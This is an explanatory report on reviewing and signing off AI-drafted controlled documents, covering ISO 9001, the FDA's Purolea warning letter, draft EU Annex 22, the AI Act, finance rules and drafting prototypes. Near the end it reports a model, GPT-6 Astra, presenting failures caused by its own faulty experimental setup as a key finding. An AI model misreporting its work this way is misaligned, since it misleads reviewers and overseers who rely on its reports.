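# Expert Review and Release of AI-Drafted Controlled Documents: Sign-off, Agreement Rates and Version Logs

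## Controlled documents and where AI enters their release

A controlled document is a document whose drafting, approval, distribution, revision and withdrawal follow a set procedure, so that only the current approved version is in use. People in factories, laboratories, hospitals and public agencies depend on such documents, which they usually did not write and often cannot check, so they rely on the procedure. Organisations now use large language models, AI systems that generate text, to write all or part of some of these documents. They need a way to hold each draft until a qualified person has approved it, and a way to tell afterwards whether that person actually checked it.

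A work instruction is the clearest example. In *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested an AI drafting system on a small assembly of six kinds of part. The worker attaches a bracket to an aluminium base plate, places a DC motor in the bracket, and secures the motor with four M4 hex bolts (4 mm thread), tightened to a torque, or turning force, of 2.5 newton-metres (Nm). A compliance report is used differently. For example, a company may report to a regulator each year that its plant kept its discharges within the permitted limit, and officials use that report to decide whether to inspect, fine or renew a permit.

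Suppose an instruction gives a torque of 25 Nm where it should give 2.5 Nm. A worker who follows it will strip the thread or snap the bolt. If it gives 0.25 Nm, the bolt will be barely tight and vibration can loosen it. That is arguably worse, because a snapped bolt is obvious at the bench but a loose one may leave the factory. Every unit built under that version will have the same fault. D'Souza and colleagues therefore class a wrong torque as an engineering defect, not merely a language defect, and they class a missing warning to disconnect the power the same way.

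An unsupported statement causes harm more slowly. Suppose the report states that the plant met its limit in all twelve months, but the laboratory has results for only eleven. The statement may be true, but the company has vouched for something it cannot prove. The regulator may have skipped an inspection because of it, and once an inspector asks for the twelfth result, the rest of the report becomes doubtful too.

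### The life of a document

*Control of documents*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), requires an organisation to have a written procedure for approving documents before use, reviewing and re-approving them when necessary, marking changes and the current version, and preventing the unintended use of obsolete copies. The last requirement is easy to overlook, but a correct new instruction does little good if staff still work from last year's printout.

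In practice these controls become a sequence of steps. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most of them in its guidance standard ISO 10013, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2021), under headings that run from responsibility for creation to retention and disposition. For the motor instruction, after a change of bolt, the sequence would go roughly like this:

1. Request. A design engineer has specified a different bolt, so the old torque no longer applies. The engineer asks for a changed instruction and gives the reason.
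2. Draft. The author writes the new text from approved sources: the drawing, the parts list and the torque specification.
3. Technical review. Someone who knows the work checks the draft against those sources and against the bench itself, where the wrench may turn out not to reach the bolt.
4. Approval. An authorised person signs off. Sign-off means that person's named, recorded approval of one exact version, so it does not cover anything that someone changes later.
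5. Release. The organisation makes the approved version the one that people must work from, sets the date on which it takes effect, and removes the old version from use.
6. Training. The assemblers learn what has changed. They have to do so before the effective date, a point that the software vendor Uncountable stresses in Uncountable's *ISO 9001:2026 is here. Is your quality evidence ready?*
7. Revision. A later change sends the document back to the first step, and the new version needs its own review and sign-off.
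8. Withdrawal. When production of the assembly ends, the organisation takes the instruction out of use and keeps a marked copy for as long as its retention rule demands.

The compliance report follows the same path up to approval, and the company then releases it by filing it with the regulator. Quality in Construction's *ISO 9001 Document Control*, a practitioner's guide, distinguishes a document, which describes what should happen and may change, from a record, which is evidence of what happened and should not change. Once filed, the report is a record. If the company finds an error, it can send the regulator an authorised correction but cannot quietly replace the original, so the check before release matters even more for a report than for an instruction.

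### Who does what

Document control usually involves four roles, though their titles vary between organisations. The author writes the draft. The reviewer checks its content and needs to know the subject well enough to spot a wrong number. The approver has the authority to release the document and is accountable for that decision. The document owner is responsible for the document over its whole life, including noticing when it goes out of date. One person may hold several of these roles, particularly in a small firm, but under most procedures the author and approver are different people.

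The main reason for having someone other than the author approve a document is that authors read what they meant to write. An assembler who has fitted a thousand of these motors may leave out the step of disconnecting the power and not notice the gap on rereading, because in practice the step always happens. A second reader has only the written text to go on. Authors also want the job finished, while an approver who did not write the text has less of a stake in its already being right. ISO applies similar reasoning to audits. Under the final draft of its quality standard, *Quality management systems* (2026), an auditor can show independence by having no responsibility for the activity being audited.

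How strictly an organisation must separate the roles depends on its field. ISO's general quality standard requires review and approval but leaves top management to assign responsibilities and authorities. Drug manufacturers have less freedom, because the law gives a quality unit the authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches.

### Document control under ISO 9001

That general standard is ISO 9001, the most widely used standard for quality management. As of December 2026, the current edition is the sixth, ISO 9001:2026, which ISO published on 16 September. It replaces the 2015 edition and a 2024 amendment. Global ACI, which sets requirements for the bodies that accredit certifiers, allows three years for the transition. From 31 March 2028, certifiers may issue new certificates only to the 2026 edition. *Neue ISO 9001 macht Qualität noch deutlicher zur Führungsaufgabe*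 (2026), a press release from the German standards institute DIN, gives September 2029 as the end of the transition. Accreditation bodies have until the end of March 2027 to prepare, so an auditor who visits a factory this month is probably still using the 2015 text.

The two editions seem to differ little on document control. Both put the requirements in clause 7.5, and none of the six main changes listed in the foreword to the new edition's final draft is directly about document control. *Documented Information as per ISO 9001:2015* (2019), a blog copy of the 2015 clause, sets out the requirements. Whoever creates or updates a document must identify it (by title, date, author or reference number, for example), choose a suitable format and medium, and have it reviewed and approved "for suitability and adequacy". The organisation must then make it available where and when people need it,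 protect it from improper use and loss of integrity, and control its distribution, access, storage, changes and retention.

Some vocabulary has changed. The 2015 edition had organisations "maintain" the documents that people follow and "retain" the records that prove what happened. The new wording is "available" and "available as evidence". Stapleton, who trains auditors, simplifies the distinction in *ISO Revisions* to whether a person needs to use the information or show it. For example, an assembler uses the motor instruction, and the company shows its compliance report. Clause 7.5 applies to both. Drafting guidance in ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* extends the clause to every mention of "documented information", ISO's term for documents and records. ISO wrote that 2023 draft for all its management standards and later withdrew it.

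ISO 9001 does not require work instructions, but ISO (2019), in its guidance on the 2015 edition, lists them among the documents that can add value and says that clause 7.5 covers them where they exist. ISO's definition also allows documented information to come "from any source". A draft from a language model therefore falls under the same control as a draft from an engineer, and the organisation cannot excuse a missing review on the grounds that a machine wrote the text.

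### Where AI enters, and what it changes

AI can enter this sequence at several points before approval. Most obviously, it can write the first draft of the steps from the parts list and the torque specification. It can also revise a document, for instance by updating every instruction that mentions a bolt that has been replaced. It can summarise sources, so that the author of the compliance report reads two pages on the year's laboratory results instead of four hundred. And it can run a pre-check, looking for gaps and contradictions in a draft before a person sees it.

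AI summaries probably deserve the most suspicion. A reviewer who checks an AI draft against an AI summary has not checked it against the source, and if the summary changed eleven months to twelve, the draft and the summary will still agree. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), an article on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for drugs, recommends that firms assemble the approved source documents before drafting starts and never use AI to establish the factual basis. It sensibly lets informal drafting stay informal but calls for the output to enter a defined review path once AI creates or revises a controlled record.

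Pre-checks have their own weaknesses. The system that D'Souza and colleagues built applies fixed rules to part names, then has a model from the same family as the one that wrote the draft check each sentence. One rule attaches an electrical warning to any part with "motor" in its name. In a single run on a motor assembly built into the software, the rule put the warning on the motor and also on the motor bracket, which is not an electrical part. The model's check added no flags. One run can't establish an error rate, but it does show that a pre-check gives the reviewer more material to judge. A second pass by a similar model is also hardly the independent reading that a human reviewer is supposed to provide.

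When a model writes the drafts, drafting takes much less time than review. In that same run, the model wrote its six sentences in about 8 to 15 seconds, and the whole process, including diagrams and automated checks, took 20 to 35 seconds. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of the six steps needs twelve minutes. When people wrote the drafts, their writing speed limited how much arrived for review. Without that limit, an organisation that drafts ten times as many instructions with the same reviewers will in effect review each one less, even if nobody intended that.

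Errors in AI drafts are also harder to see. A hurried human writer often leaves a visible gap, such as a blank where the torque should be or a note to ask someone about it, while a model tends to fill the gap. BioPharm International describes failures of this kind: a procedure with a generic manufacturing step that does not match the site's equipment, and a production record that reads fluently but lacks a required verification step. Good prose used to be weak evidence that the writer had taken care, but it is not evidence of care in an AI draft.

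A reviewer would also normally ask the author why a line is there. An engineer can answer that the 2.5 came from a particular revision of a particular drawing. A model will also give an answer, but it generates that answer when asked, and the answer may not match how the number got into the draft. The reason therefore has to be supplied with the draft. D'Souza and colleagues do this by giving the model only the stored data for one step at a time, so that a reviewer can trace the torque in the sentence back to the field that holds it. They also instruct the model not to add other facts, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee compliance.

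AI drafting can weaken the separation of author and approver. If an engineer prompts a model, edits the result and signs it off, the form may show an AI author and a human approver, even though the only person who has read the text also shaped it. It seems safer to treat whoever prompts and edits as the author and to have someone else approve the document.

### AI suggestions and the reviewer's four actions

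An AI suggestion is the unit of AI-drafted content that a reviewer decides on, which may be a sentence, a step, a field, a finding or a whole draft. The choice of unit affects how many suggestions count as accepted. Suppose a reviewer corrects one torque in a six-step instruction. If each step is a suggestion, the reviewer accepted five and edited one, but if the whole draft is a single suggestion, the reviewer accepted none.

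A reviewer can accept a suggestion unchanged, edit it or reject it. In the motor instruction, the reviewer accepts the step that calls for four M4 bolts at 2.5 Nm, but would edit it if the draft had given 25 Nm. The reviewer should reject the electrical warning on the bracket, although a cautious reviewer might leave it in as harmless. Edits differ in importance. Changing "fasten" to "tighten" and changing 25 to 2.5 are both edits, but only the second prevents a broken bolt. Moving a step, which the software of D'Souza and colleagues also allows, is an edit to the sequence. None of these decisions is a sign-off, so an authorised person must still approve the complete version even if the reviewer accepts every sentence.

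The fourth action is to add what is missing. Suppose the design calls for thread-locking compound on the bolts and the draft omits it. The reviewer has no suggestion to accept or reject, and noticing the omission takes knowledge of the job as well as careful reading. Any tally that starts from the AI's suggestions also misses omissions. In this example, the motor would shake loose even if the reviewer had rightly accepted every sentence of the draft.

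## What rules and inspectors require before release

### The Purolea warning letter

Omissions were also part of the trouble at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected from 28 to 30 October 2025. According to the agency's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner said she had used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to write specifications, procedures and master production records. A plant makes every batch of a drug from its master production record, so a mistake in the record is repeated in every batch. Nobody had adequately reviewed what the AI wrote. The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its process, which means gathering evidence that it reliably yields a drug that meets its specification.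 The owner replied that she had not known the law required validation because the AI agent never told her.

The FDA classed the failure to review the AI's documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the US rules on drug manufacturing, which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The agency cited 21 CFR 211.100 for the missing validation. That provision requires written production procedures and requires the quality unit to review and approve them, including any changes. Both provisions date from 1978 and don't mention AI, but they apply no matter who or what wrote the draft. US law counts a drug as adulterated if the firm's manufacturing controls fall short of these rules, even when nobody has found a fault in the drug itself.

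Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for work such as writing procedures, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. The FDA also wants notice before production resumes and advises the firm to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation.

Review alone might not have been enough for Purolea, though. The owner did not know that the law required validation, so she could have read every line of the AI-written procedures without noticing that it was missing. The approval rule only works if the approver knows what the document should contain.

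Most of the letter has nothing to do with AI. The FDA investigator saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outside. Purolea had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes, and had relied on suppliers' certificates it had never checked instead of properly testing its ingredients. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of its products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, had no FDA approval. A firm that doesn't review its batch records would probably not have reviewed procedures written by a person either. So the case is good evidence of how the FDA interprets its rules, but there is little to learn from it about how AI drafting affects a company with a working quality unit.

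It is also unclear how much review would have satisfied the FDA. Michael Davis, acting director of the agency's drug centre, has since said that an "expert human representative" of the quality unit must clear AI output before anyone acts on it, as quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). "Expert" goes further than the warning letter's "authorized", but Davis didn't specify the minimum that the expert must do. The article suggests that a firm might review less as it gathers evidence that its AI tool is reliable, but notes that quality staff have no incentive to do so while the FDA might hold them responsible for the result. This encourages staff to check carefully but doesn't give them more time to do it.

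### Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators are trying to make the amount of review depend on how risky the use is. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) inspectors' working group has drafted an annex on AI for the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, working with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national drug inspectorates agree on common standards. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the aim was to support innovation and keep international standards aligned. The group also revised the EU's rules on documentation and computerised systems at the same time, including those on electronic signatures.

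PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to AI in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it allows only models that do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. Language models generally fail the second condition because they choose each word partly at random. The regulators therefore wrote that generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Firms may use it in non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose.

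The regulators' wording does not settle whether writing a master production record is a critical use. A firm could argue that the impact is indirect, because a person approves the text before anyone works from it. An inspector could answer that a wrong quantity in the record goes into every batch, and that the approval itself is in doubt. In its response to the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body, pointed out that the regulators had not explained what a "direct impact" is, and warned that cautious firms would read the term broadly and put off using AI (ISPE, 2025).

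There are practical reasons for keeping language models out of critical work. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) identifies four controls in the draft that a manufacturer could hardly apply to a language model. The firm must show that its test cases were not in the model's training data, but it cannot inspect the training data of a model it bought. It must record which features of the input led to a decision, but a language model's own account of its reasons is unreliable. It should have the model flag doubtful cases as undecided, yet a language model can assign a high probability to a fluent but false sentence. And it must control changes to the model, which a vendor may update on its own schedule.

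ISPE nevertheless asked the regulators to allow generative AI in critical uses where a firm can justify it on risk grounds. It argued that risk comes in degrees and that dividing uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies it. It also suggested measures such as coherence and relevance, which suit generated text better than the error rates normally used for classifiers. Those two measures seem weak for a controlled document, because an instruction to tighten four bolts to 25 Nm can be coherent and relevant even if that torque would strip the thread. ISPE's other suggestions, which include measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, look more useful.

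#### More review where there is less testing

Two clauses of the draft matter most for people who review AI output. Clause 3.3 applies when a model informs a person's decision and the firm has tested the model less because that person is there. The firm should then include the person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the person's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, the firm should also keep records of the review, and may need to have someone check every output under a set procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model.

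A firm can in effect test the model less if it does more to show that its reviewer is reliable. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade and considers the reviewer's side harder, because most teams have far more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently. Clause 4.3 is similarly difficult to meet, because it requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The firm therefore needs to know how often its people make mistakes today, which most organisations have never measured, according to Drapeau.

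Bhandari also describes a client whose reviewers approved errors that none of them could have been expected to see. The client, a European drug company, used an AI tool to classify deviations (departures from the approved process) by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then sorted the results by site and found that every deviation from one site had been rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave a low score when it did not find words it knew, such as "sterile". Pharmaceutical Online gives no counts, and the case concerns classifications rather than drafted documents, but the same thing could easily happen with work instructions. If a model leaves out the thread-locking compound only for one product line,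 a reviewer who sees one instruction a week may assume the design doesn't call for it.

ISPE found clause 10.5 too prescriptive. It preferred automated monitoring that flags anomalies to experts, so that people review closely only when necessary. This would save a lot of time, and monitoring across many outputs might have caught the packaging site earlier. However, AI drafts tend to contain errors that produce no anomaly, such as a plausible number in place of a missing one, so the proposal depends on evidence that the monitoring catches them.

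Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 were written for the models that the annex covers, which do not include language models. A company that uses a language model for non-critical work "may" consider the annex's principles where they apply. The only firm expectation in the draft for an AI-written procedure is therefore that a qualified person takes responsibility for it.

#### The workshop and the state of the text

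The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. In February the EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the annex. Industry associations told the agency that generative AI should be possible even in critical uses if supported by a robust risk management framework. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that opposition to banning a whole technology was one of the most significant themes in the comments.

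The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. The questions on the event's page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, mostly concern "guardrails", technical safeguards meant to prevent or contain a model's errors. The agency asked how reliably guardrails stop fabricated data, what human oversight is still needed with them in place, and what evidence would show that they work. It also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. It expected the workshop to produce a report.

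A month earlier, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, had said that the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and products, and by how well a firm can reduce the risks, instead of by whether its output varies (Cell & Gene, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026). Drapeau doubts that regulators would hold such a workshop if they had no intention of reconsidering the technology. That seems a fair reading, though the agency has not committed itself.

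The exclusion is still only a published draft position and does not yet bind manufacturers. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the group is due to give the European Commission a final text by the end of December. The agency said in February that it also expected publication by then, which looks optimistic if the Commission will only receive the text this quarter.

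### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

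Few drafting tools will have to meet these requirements. The Act classes a system as high-risk in two main cases. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and lifts. In the second, it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, deciding on public benefits or assessing evidence in criminal cases. Neither list covers writing a work instruction for a motor or a report on a plant's discharges. Even a system used in an Annex III area is generally not high-risk if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A tool that tidies the language of an interviewer's notes would probably not be high-risk, but one that writes the assessment of the applicant probably would be.

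The Act sorts systems by purpose and leaves the safety of the motor to product and workplace laws. The result can look odd, because a wrong torque is more likely to injure someone than a rejected job application is.

Organisations that fall under Article 14 have more time to comply because an amendment this year postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027, according to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026).

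Article 50 of the Act applies to more documents. An organisation that uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Article 50 would not cover an internal work instruction. It might cover a company's published report on its pollution, but the company could omit the disclosure if someone had reviewed the report and the company took responsibility for it.

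The exemption requires much less than a sign-off. The responsible party can be the company itself, so no individual has to sign the text, and the article does not specify how thorough the review must be. The exemption also covers only labelling, so a reviewed report without a label can still contain errors, such as claiming twelve months of results when the laboratory has eleven. A company that relies on the exemption would be wise to keep some record of the review, because otherwise it has no evidence that the review took place.

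### Finance

Securities regulators take a different approach, classifying how closely people are involved. On 25 May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026), the toolkit is non-binding and covers everything from older forms of machine learning to AI agents. *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, by the software vendor ipushpull, lists four levels of human oversight and says supervisors should work out which one a firm's system is at.

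A letter to a firm's clients illustrates the usual meanings of the common names for these levels. With a human in control, an adviser makes every decision and may use AI for ideas or wording. With a human in the loop, the AI drafts the letter and the adviser must approve it before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the AI sends letters by itself while the adviser watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the AI sends letters and nobody watches. A controlled document needs one of the first two levels because someone has to approve it before release.

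A firm's description of its arrangement may differ from what happens in practice. An adviser who approves 300 letters in an hour has twelve seconds for each. That adviser is in the loop on paper, but in practice is closer to observing the process than reviewing the letters. Supervisors may soon know more about what firms do. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) notes that IOSCO will next examine industry practice in governance, disclosure and recordkeeping, and surveyed firms about it until 26 June.

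Finance has binding rules on approval that predate generative AI. In the United States, Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, covers "retail communications", meaning written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. With some exceptions, a registered principal (a supervisor who holds the appropriate licence) must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA. The firm must keep a record of the principal's name and the date of approval. Like the drug rules, Rule 2210 applies whether a person or a model wrote the text.

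### What a sign-off should prove

FINRA's rule and the FDA's letter both require an authorised person to approve each document. The advantages are that an inspector can check for the approval in minutes and the approver cannot later blame the software. Drapeau likewise argues that people can share the work with models but not the signature. US drug rules go further for master production records. Under 21 CFR 211.186, one person must prepare, date and sign the record, and a second must independently check, date and sign it. That requirement is hard to meet when an AI agent writes the record and the only person involved approves it.

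But a signature shows only that somebody approved the document. If Purolea's owner had signed every AI-written procedure, the files would have looked much better, but validation would still have been missing. In Bhandari's case, the quality team approved every classification, but those approvals did not reveal the problem at the packaging site.

Drapeau wants evidence that a reviewer is qualified to review the output of one system, at one version, for one use, against criteria set in advance. In his view, the firm has to reassess the qualification if any of these changes, and taking a course isn't enough to make someone "AI qualified". He argues that a firm should test the AI system and the reviewer together, as makers of sterile drugs test their filling lines and operators. In that test, the operators run the whole process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug, and if microbes grow,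 both the line and the operators fail.

He also proposes testing whether the reviewer can spot a made-up reference, or a fact that the model has altered, under realistic time pressure. For the motor instruction, a firm might give the reviewer ten drafts, one with a torque of 25 Nm and another without the warning to disconnect the power, and see whether the reviewer finds both errors. This test would have exposed the problem at Purolea quickly if one of the drafts had left out process validation.

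The testing could take considerable work. Suppose a factory has 12 reviewers who each handle 3 kinds of document, and the vendor updates the model 4 times a year. If every update requires a full test, that makes 144 tests a year for one system. A firm could retest only after material updates, but Drapeau himself observes that vendors may change a hosted model in ways the customer can't see. He also has a commercial interest in the idea, because he advises companies on qualifying their workforce. I would not dismiss it for that reason, since the drug industry already qualifies people for tasks in much this way. A more basic limit is that a test shows what reviewers can do when they know they are being tested, which may differ from how they read the fortieth draft on a Friday afternoon.

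Some auditors would therefore ask for evidence that the review was actually carried out. In financial auditing, for example, a company may have a well-designed rule that a manager checks every large payment, but an auditor also wants to know whether the manager did the checking. AS 2201, the US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, has auditors test a control's design and operation separately. To test its operation, they look at whether the control works as designed and whether the person who performs it has the authority and competence to do so. Asking staff is not sufficient evidence, so auditors also watch the work, inspect documents or repeat the check themselves.

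A firm's stated control for AI drafts might be that a qualified person checks every work instruction before release. Suppose an auditor finds that reviewers approved 400 drafts last quarter, changed none of them and had each one open for about 20 seconds. All 400 signatures may be valid, but 20 seconds is very little time to compare six steps with a drawing and a torque specification. The lack of changes is harder to interpret, because the drafts might have been good. The auditor could find out by having someone else check a sample of the released instructions against their sources, or the firm could put known mistakes into some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

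These kinds of evidence complement one another, and a firm should collect them all if it can afford to. A signature establishes who is accountable, a test shows that the person was able to do the job, and only evidence from ordinary working days can show that they did it. If I could add only one to the signature, I would choose the repeat check of a sample, because it also identifies weak reviewers and still works when the vendor changes the model without notice.

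None of the rules described here expressly requires a firm to measure how many of a language model's mistakes its reviewers catch. The FDA's letter to Purolea requires review and clearance by an authorised person, but no test of how well that person reviews. Clause 3.3 of PIC/S's draft annex calls for monitoring the reviewer's consistency, but the annex does not cover the language models that write procedures.

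## Prototypes that draft the document and hold its release

Software can enforce part of a release procedure with a release gate, a lock that prevents a document from being issued until a person has reviewed it. For example, a program can keep the export button disabled, whereas a paper procedure relies on staff not to use an unapproved draft. Several research groups have built systems that draft a document and hold it for review, or that check a draft before a person sees it. Most of their tests were small, and most concerned drug applications, bank reports or clinical trials, so the findings may not apply to work instructions.

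### A locked export button

The system that D'Souza and colleagues built for the motor assembly writes work instructions and has a release gate. In the full design, the software reads a CAD file, the engineers' computer model of the product. It turns the file into a structured record with fixed fields for the parts (name, quantity, material, part number), the links between them, and any torque. Every later stage uses this record.

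Ordinary code then decides the order of the steps. Each link becomes a rule that one part comes before another, for example the bracket before the motor. The code finds a part that no remaining part must come before, adds it to the sequence, removes it from the list and repeats. If two parts are ready at once, it picks one and marks the choice as ambiguous for the reviewer. If the rules form a circle, no order can satisfy them all, so the code logs an inconsistency and lists the parts only as a diagnostic.

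The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then writes one sentence per step. For the bolts, it receives the name "M4 Hex Bolt", the quantity four, the material and the torque of 2.5 Nm. It is instructed to copy names, quantities and torques exactly and to give no safety advice beyond the warnings already in the record. The software stores each sentence with a fingerprint of its input, so a repeated run on the same data returns the stored sentence. Under PIC/S's draft annex, the same input should produce the same output, but the software achieves this only by repeating the model's first answer, even if that answer is wrong.

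The software then adds flags automatically. One rule flags any bolt, screw or nut that has no torque in the record, and others attach warnings to parts whose names suggest electricity, sharp edges or pressure. A second model call looks for missing safety information, ambiguous wording, missing parts and inconsistent quantities. The reviewer can edit sentences, reorder steps, resolve flags and add new ones. The software exports the PDF only after someone has resolved every required flag.

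In the single reported run, the code put the base plate first, then the bracket, motor, bolts, shaft coupler and cover plate, the only order the stored rules allowed. The bolt count of four and the 2.5 Nm figure appeared unchanged on the exported page. The model's check did not catch the false electrical warning on the bracket, as none of its four categories covers a warning that should not be there.

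The run used six parts built into the software, so it didn't test whether the software could read a real CAD file. That may be the hardest stage, since the software cannot yet work out from such a file how parts fit together. The run also included only one torque. If the model got one torque in ten wrong, a single trial would still succeed nine times out of ten. As a rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one torque in a hundred is wrong, D'Souza and colleagues would need about 300 correct ones in a row.

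The design protects against a model that invents facts, but it can't detect a wrong value in the source record, no matter how many runs are made. If an engineer had stored an incorrect torque of 25 Nm, the model would have copied it exactly, and the missing-torque rule would not have flagged it because the field was not empty.

Clearing the flags also doesn't prove that anyone read the text. In this run, the bolt step had no flags, so a reviewer could have resolved the electrical warnings on the other two steps and exported the manual without looking at the torque, the number most likely to cause damage if wrong. The published design also runs its automatic checks before the review, so a reviewer who mistypes 2.5 as 25 while editing would get no new flag.

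A stronger gate would rerun the checks after every edit and then require a sign-off. For the few values that could injure someone if wrong, it could also hide the number in the draft and have the reviewer enter it from the drawing. This would be tedious for fifty values, but it would be much harder to do without checking the drawing than clicking "resolve" is.

### Drafting for drug regulators

Drug applications provide a larger test of drafting. Before a company first gives a new drug to people in a US trial, it sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested AutoIND, a drafting tool built on GPT-4 Turbo. They used it to redraft the summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two Takeda applications that the FDA had already cleared. The first drew on 61 study reports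 (18,870 pages) and the second on 58 (11,425 pages). A writer and an engineer adjusted the prompts on five reports from each application and left those reports out of the quality assessment.

AutoIND took 3.7 hours to produce the first set of drafts and 2.6 hours to produce the second. Takeda's experienced writers estimated that each set would take about 100 hours by hand. The reported 97% saving is therefore based on comparing a measured time with an estimate, and it covers only initial drafting. The tool would still save time if repairing a set of drafts took less than about 96 hours. That seems likely, but the study did not measure repair time.

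One experienced writer scored the drafts from 0 to 3 on criteria in seven categories. The totals were 69.58% and 77.85% of the maximum, but they are hard to judge because nobody scored Takeda's original summaries in the same way. The category scores are more informative. Correctness was above 89% in every section. In the toxicology sections, though, completeness was only 32% for the first application and 59% for the second. Emphasis, or whether the draft gave prominence to the most important findings, was 6.7% and 37%.

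The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones, yet 35% of the summaries lacked essential elements of the study design, such as the number of animals in each group. They described methods at length but gave little detail about results. The model also made factual errors. It got an onset time wrong by four hours, reversed the direction of one result, and wrote that effects grew with the dose where they did not.

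Eser and colleagues nevertheless report that they found no critical regulatory errors, which is difficult to reconcile with their own definition. Their two examples of a critical error are a mistake about the highest dose that causes no observed harm and the omission of a mandatory analysis of the dose formulation, the mixture given to the animals. The drafts made both errors, assigning "no harm" doses to test-tube studies, where they make no sense, and omitting the mandatory analysis every time. Perhaps the assessor thought that these cases would not have misled a regulator, but the researchers do not explain this. Weave, which makes AutoIND, and Takeda jointly funded the work and employ most of the researchers. The detailed list of defects seems more reliable than the reported absence of critical errors.

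#### Newer models

GPT-4 Turbo was already old in 2025, and current models are much better. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its own work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, including drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it.

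*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions of both in November, along with four other models. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch's results are not comparable with AutoIND's scores because the tasks and criteria differ, but one weakness looks similar. In the October round, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic to get a message across, much as AutoIND's drafts buried their results under methods.

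Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A firm could reasonably expect similar results with simple, well-defined parts of a controlled document, such as a parts table, before it sees them with a whole procedure.

The remaining errors may be harder to spot. In one Epoch task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was accurate, so a reviewer who checked only the number would have approved the finding.

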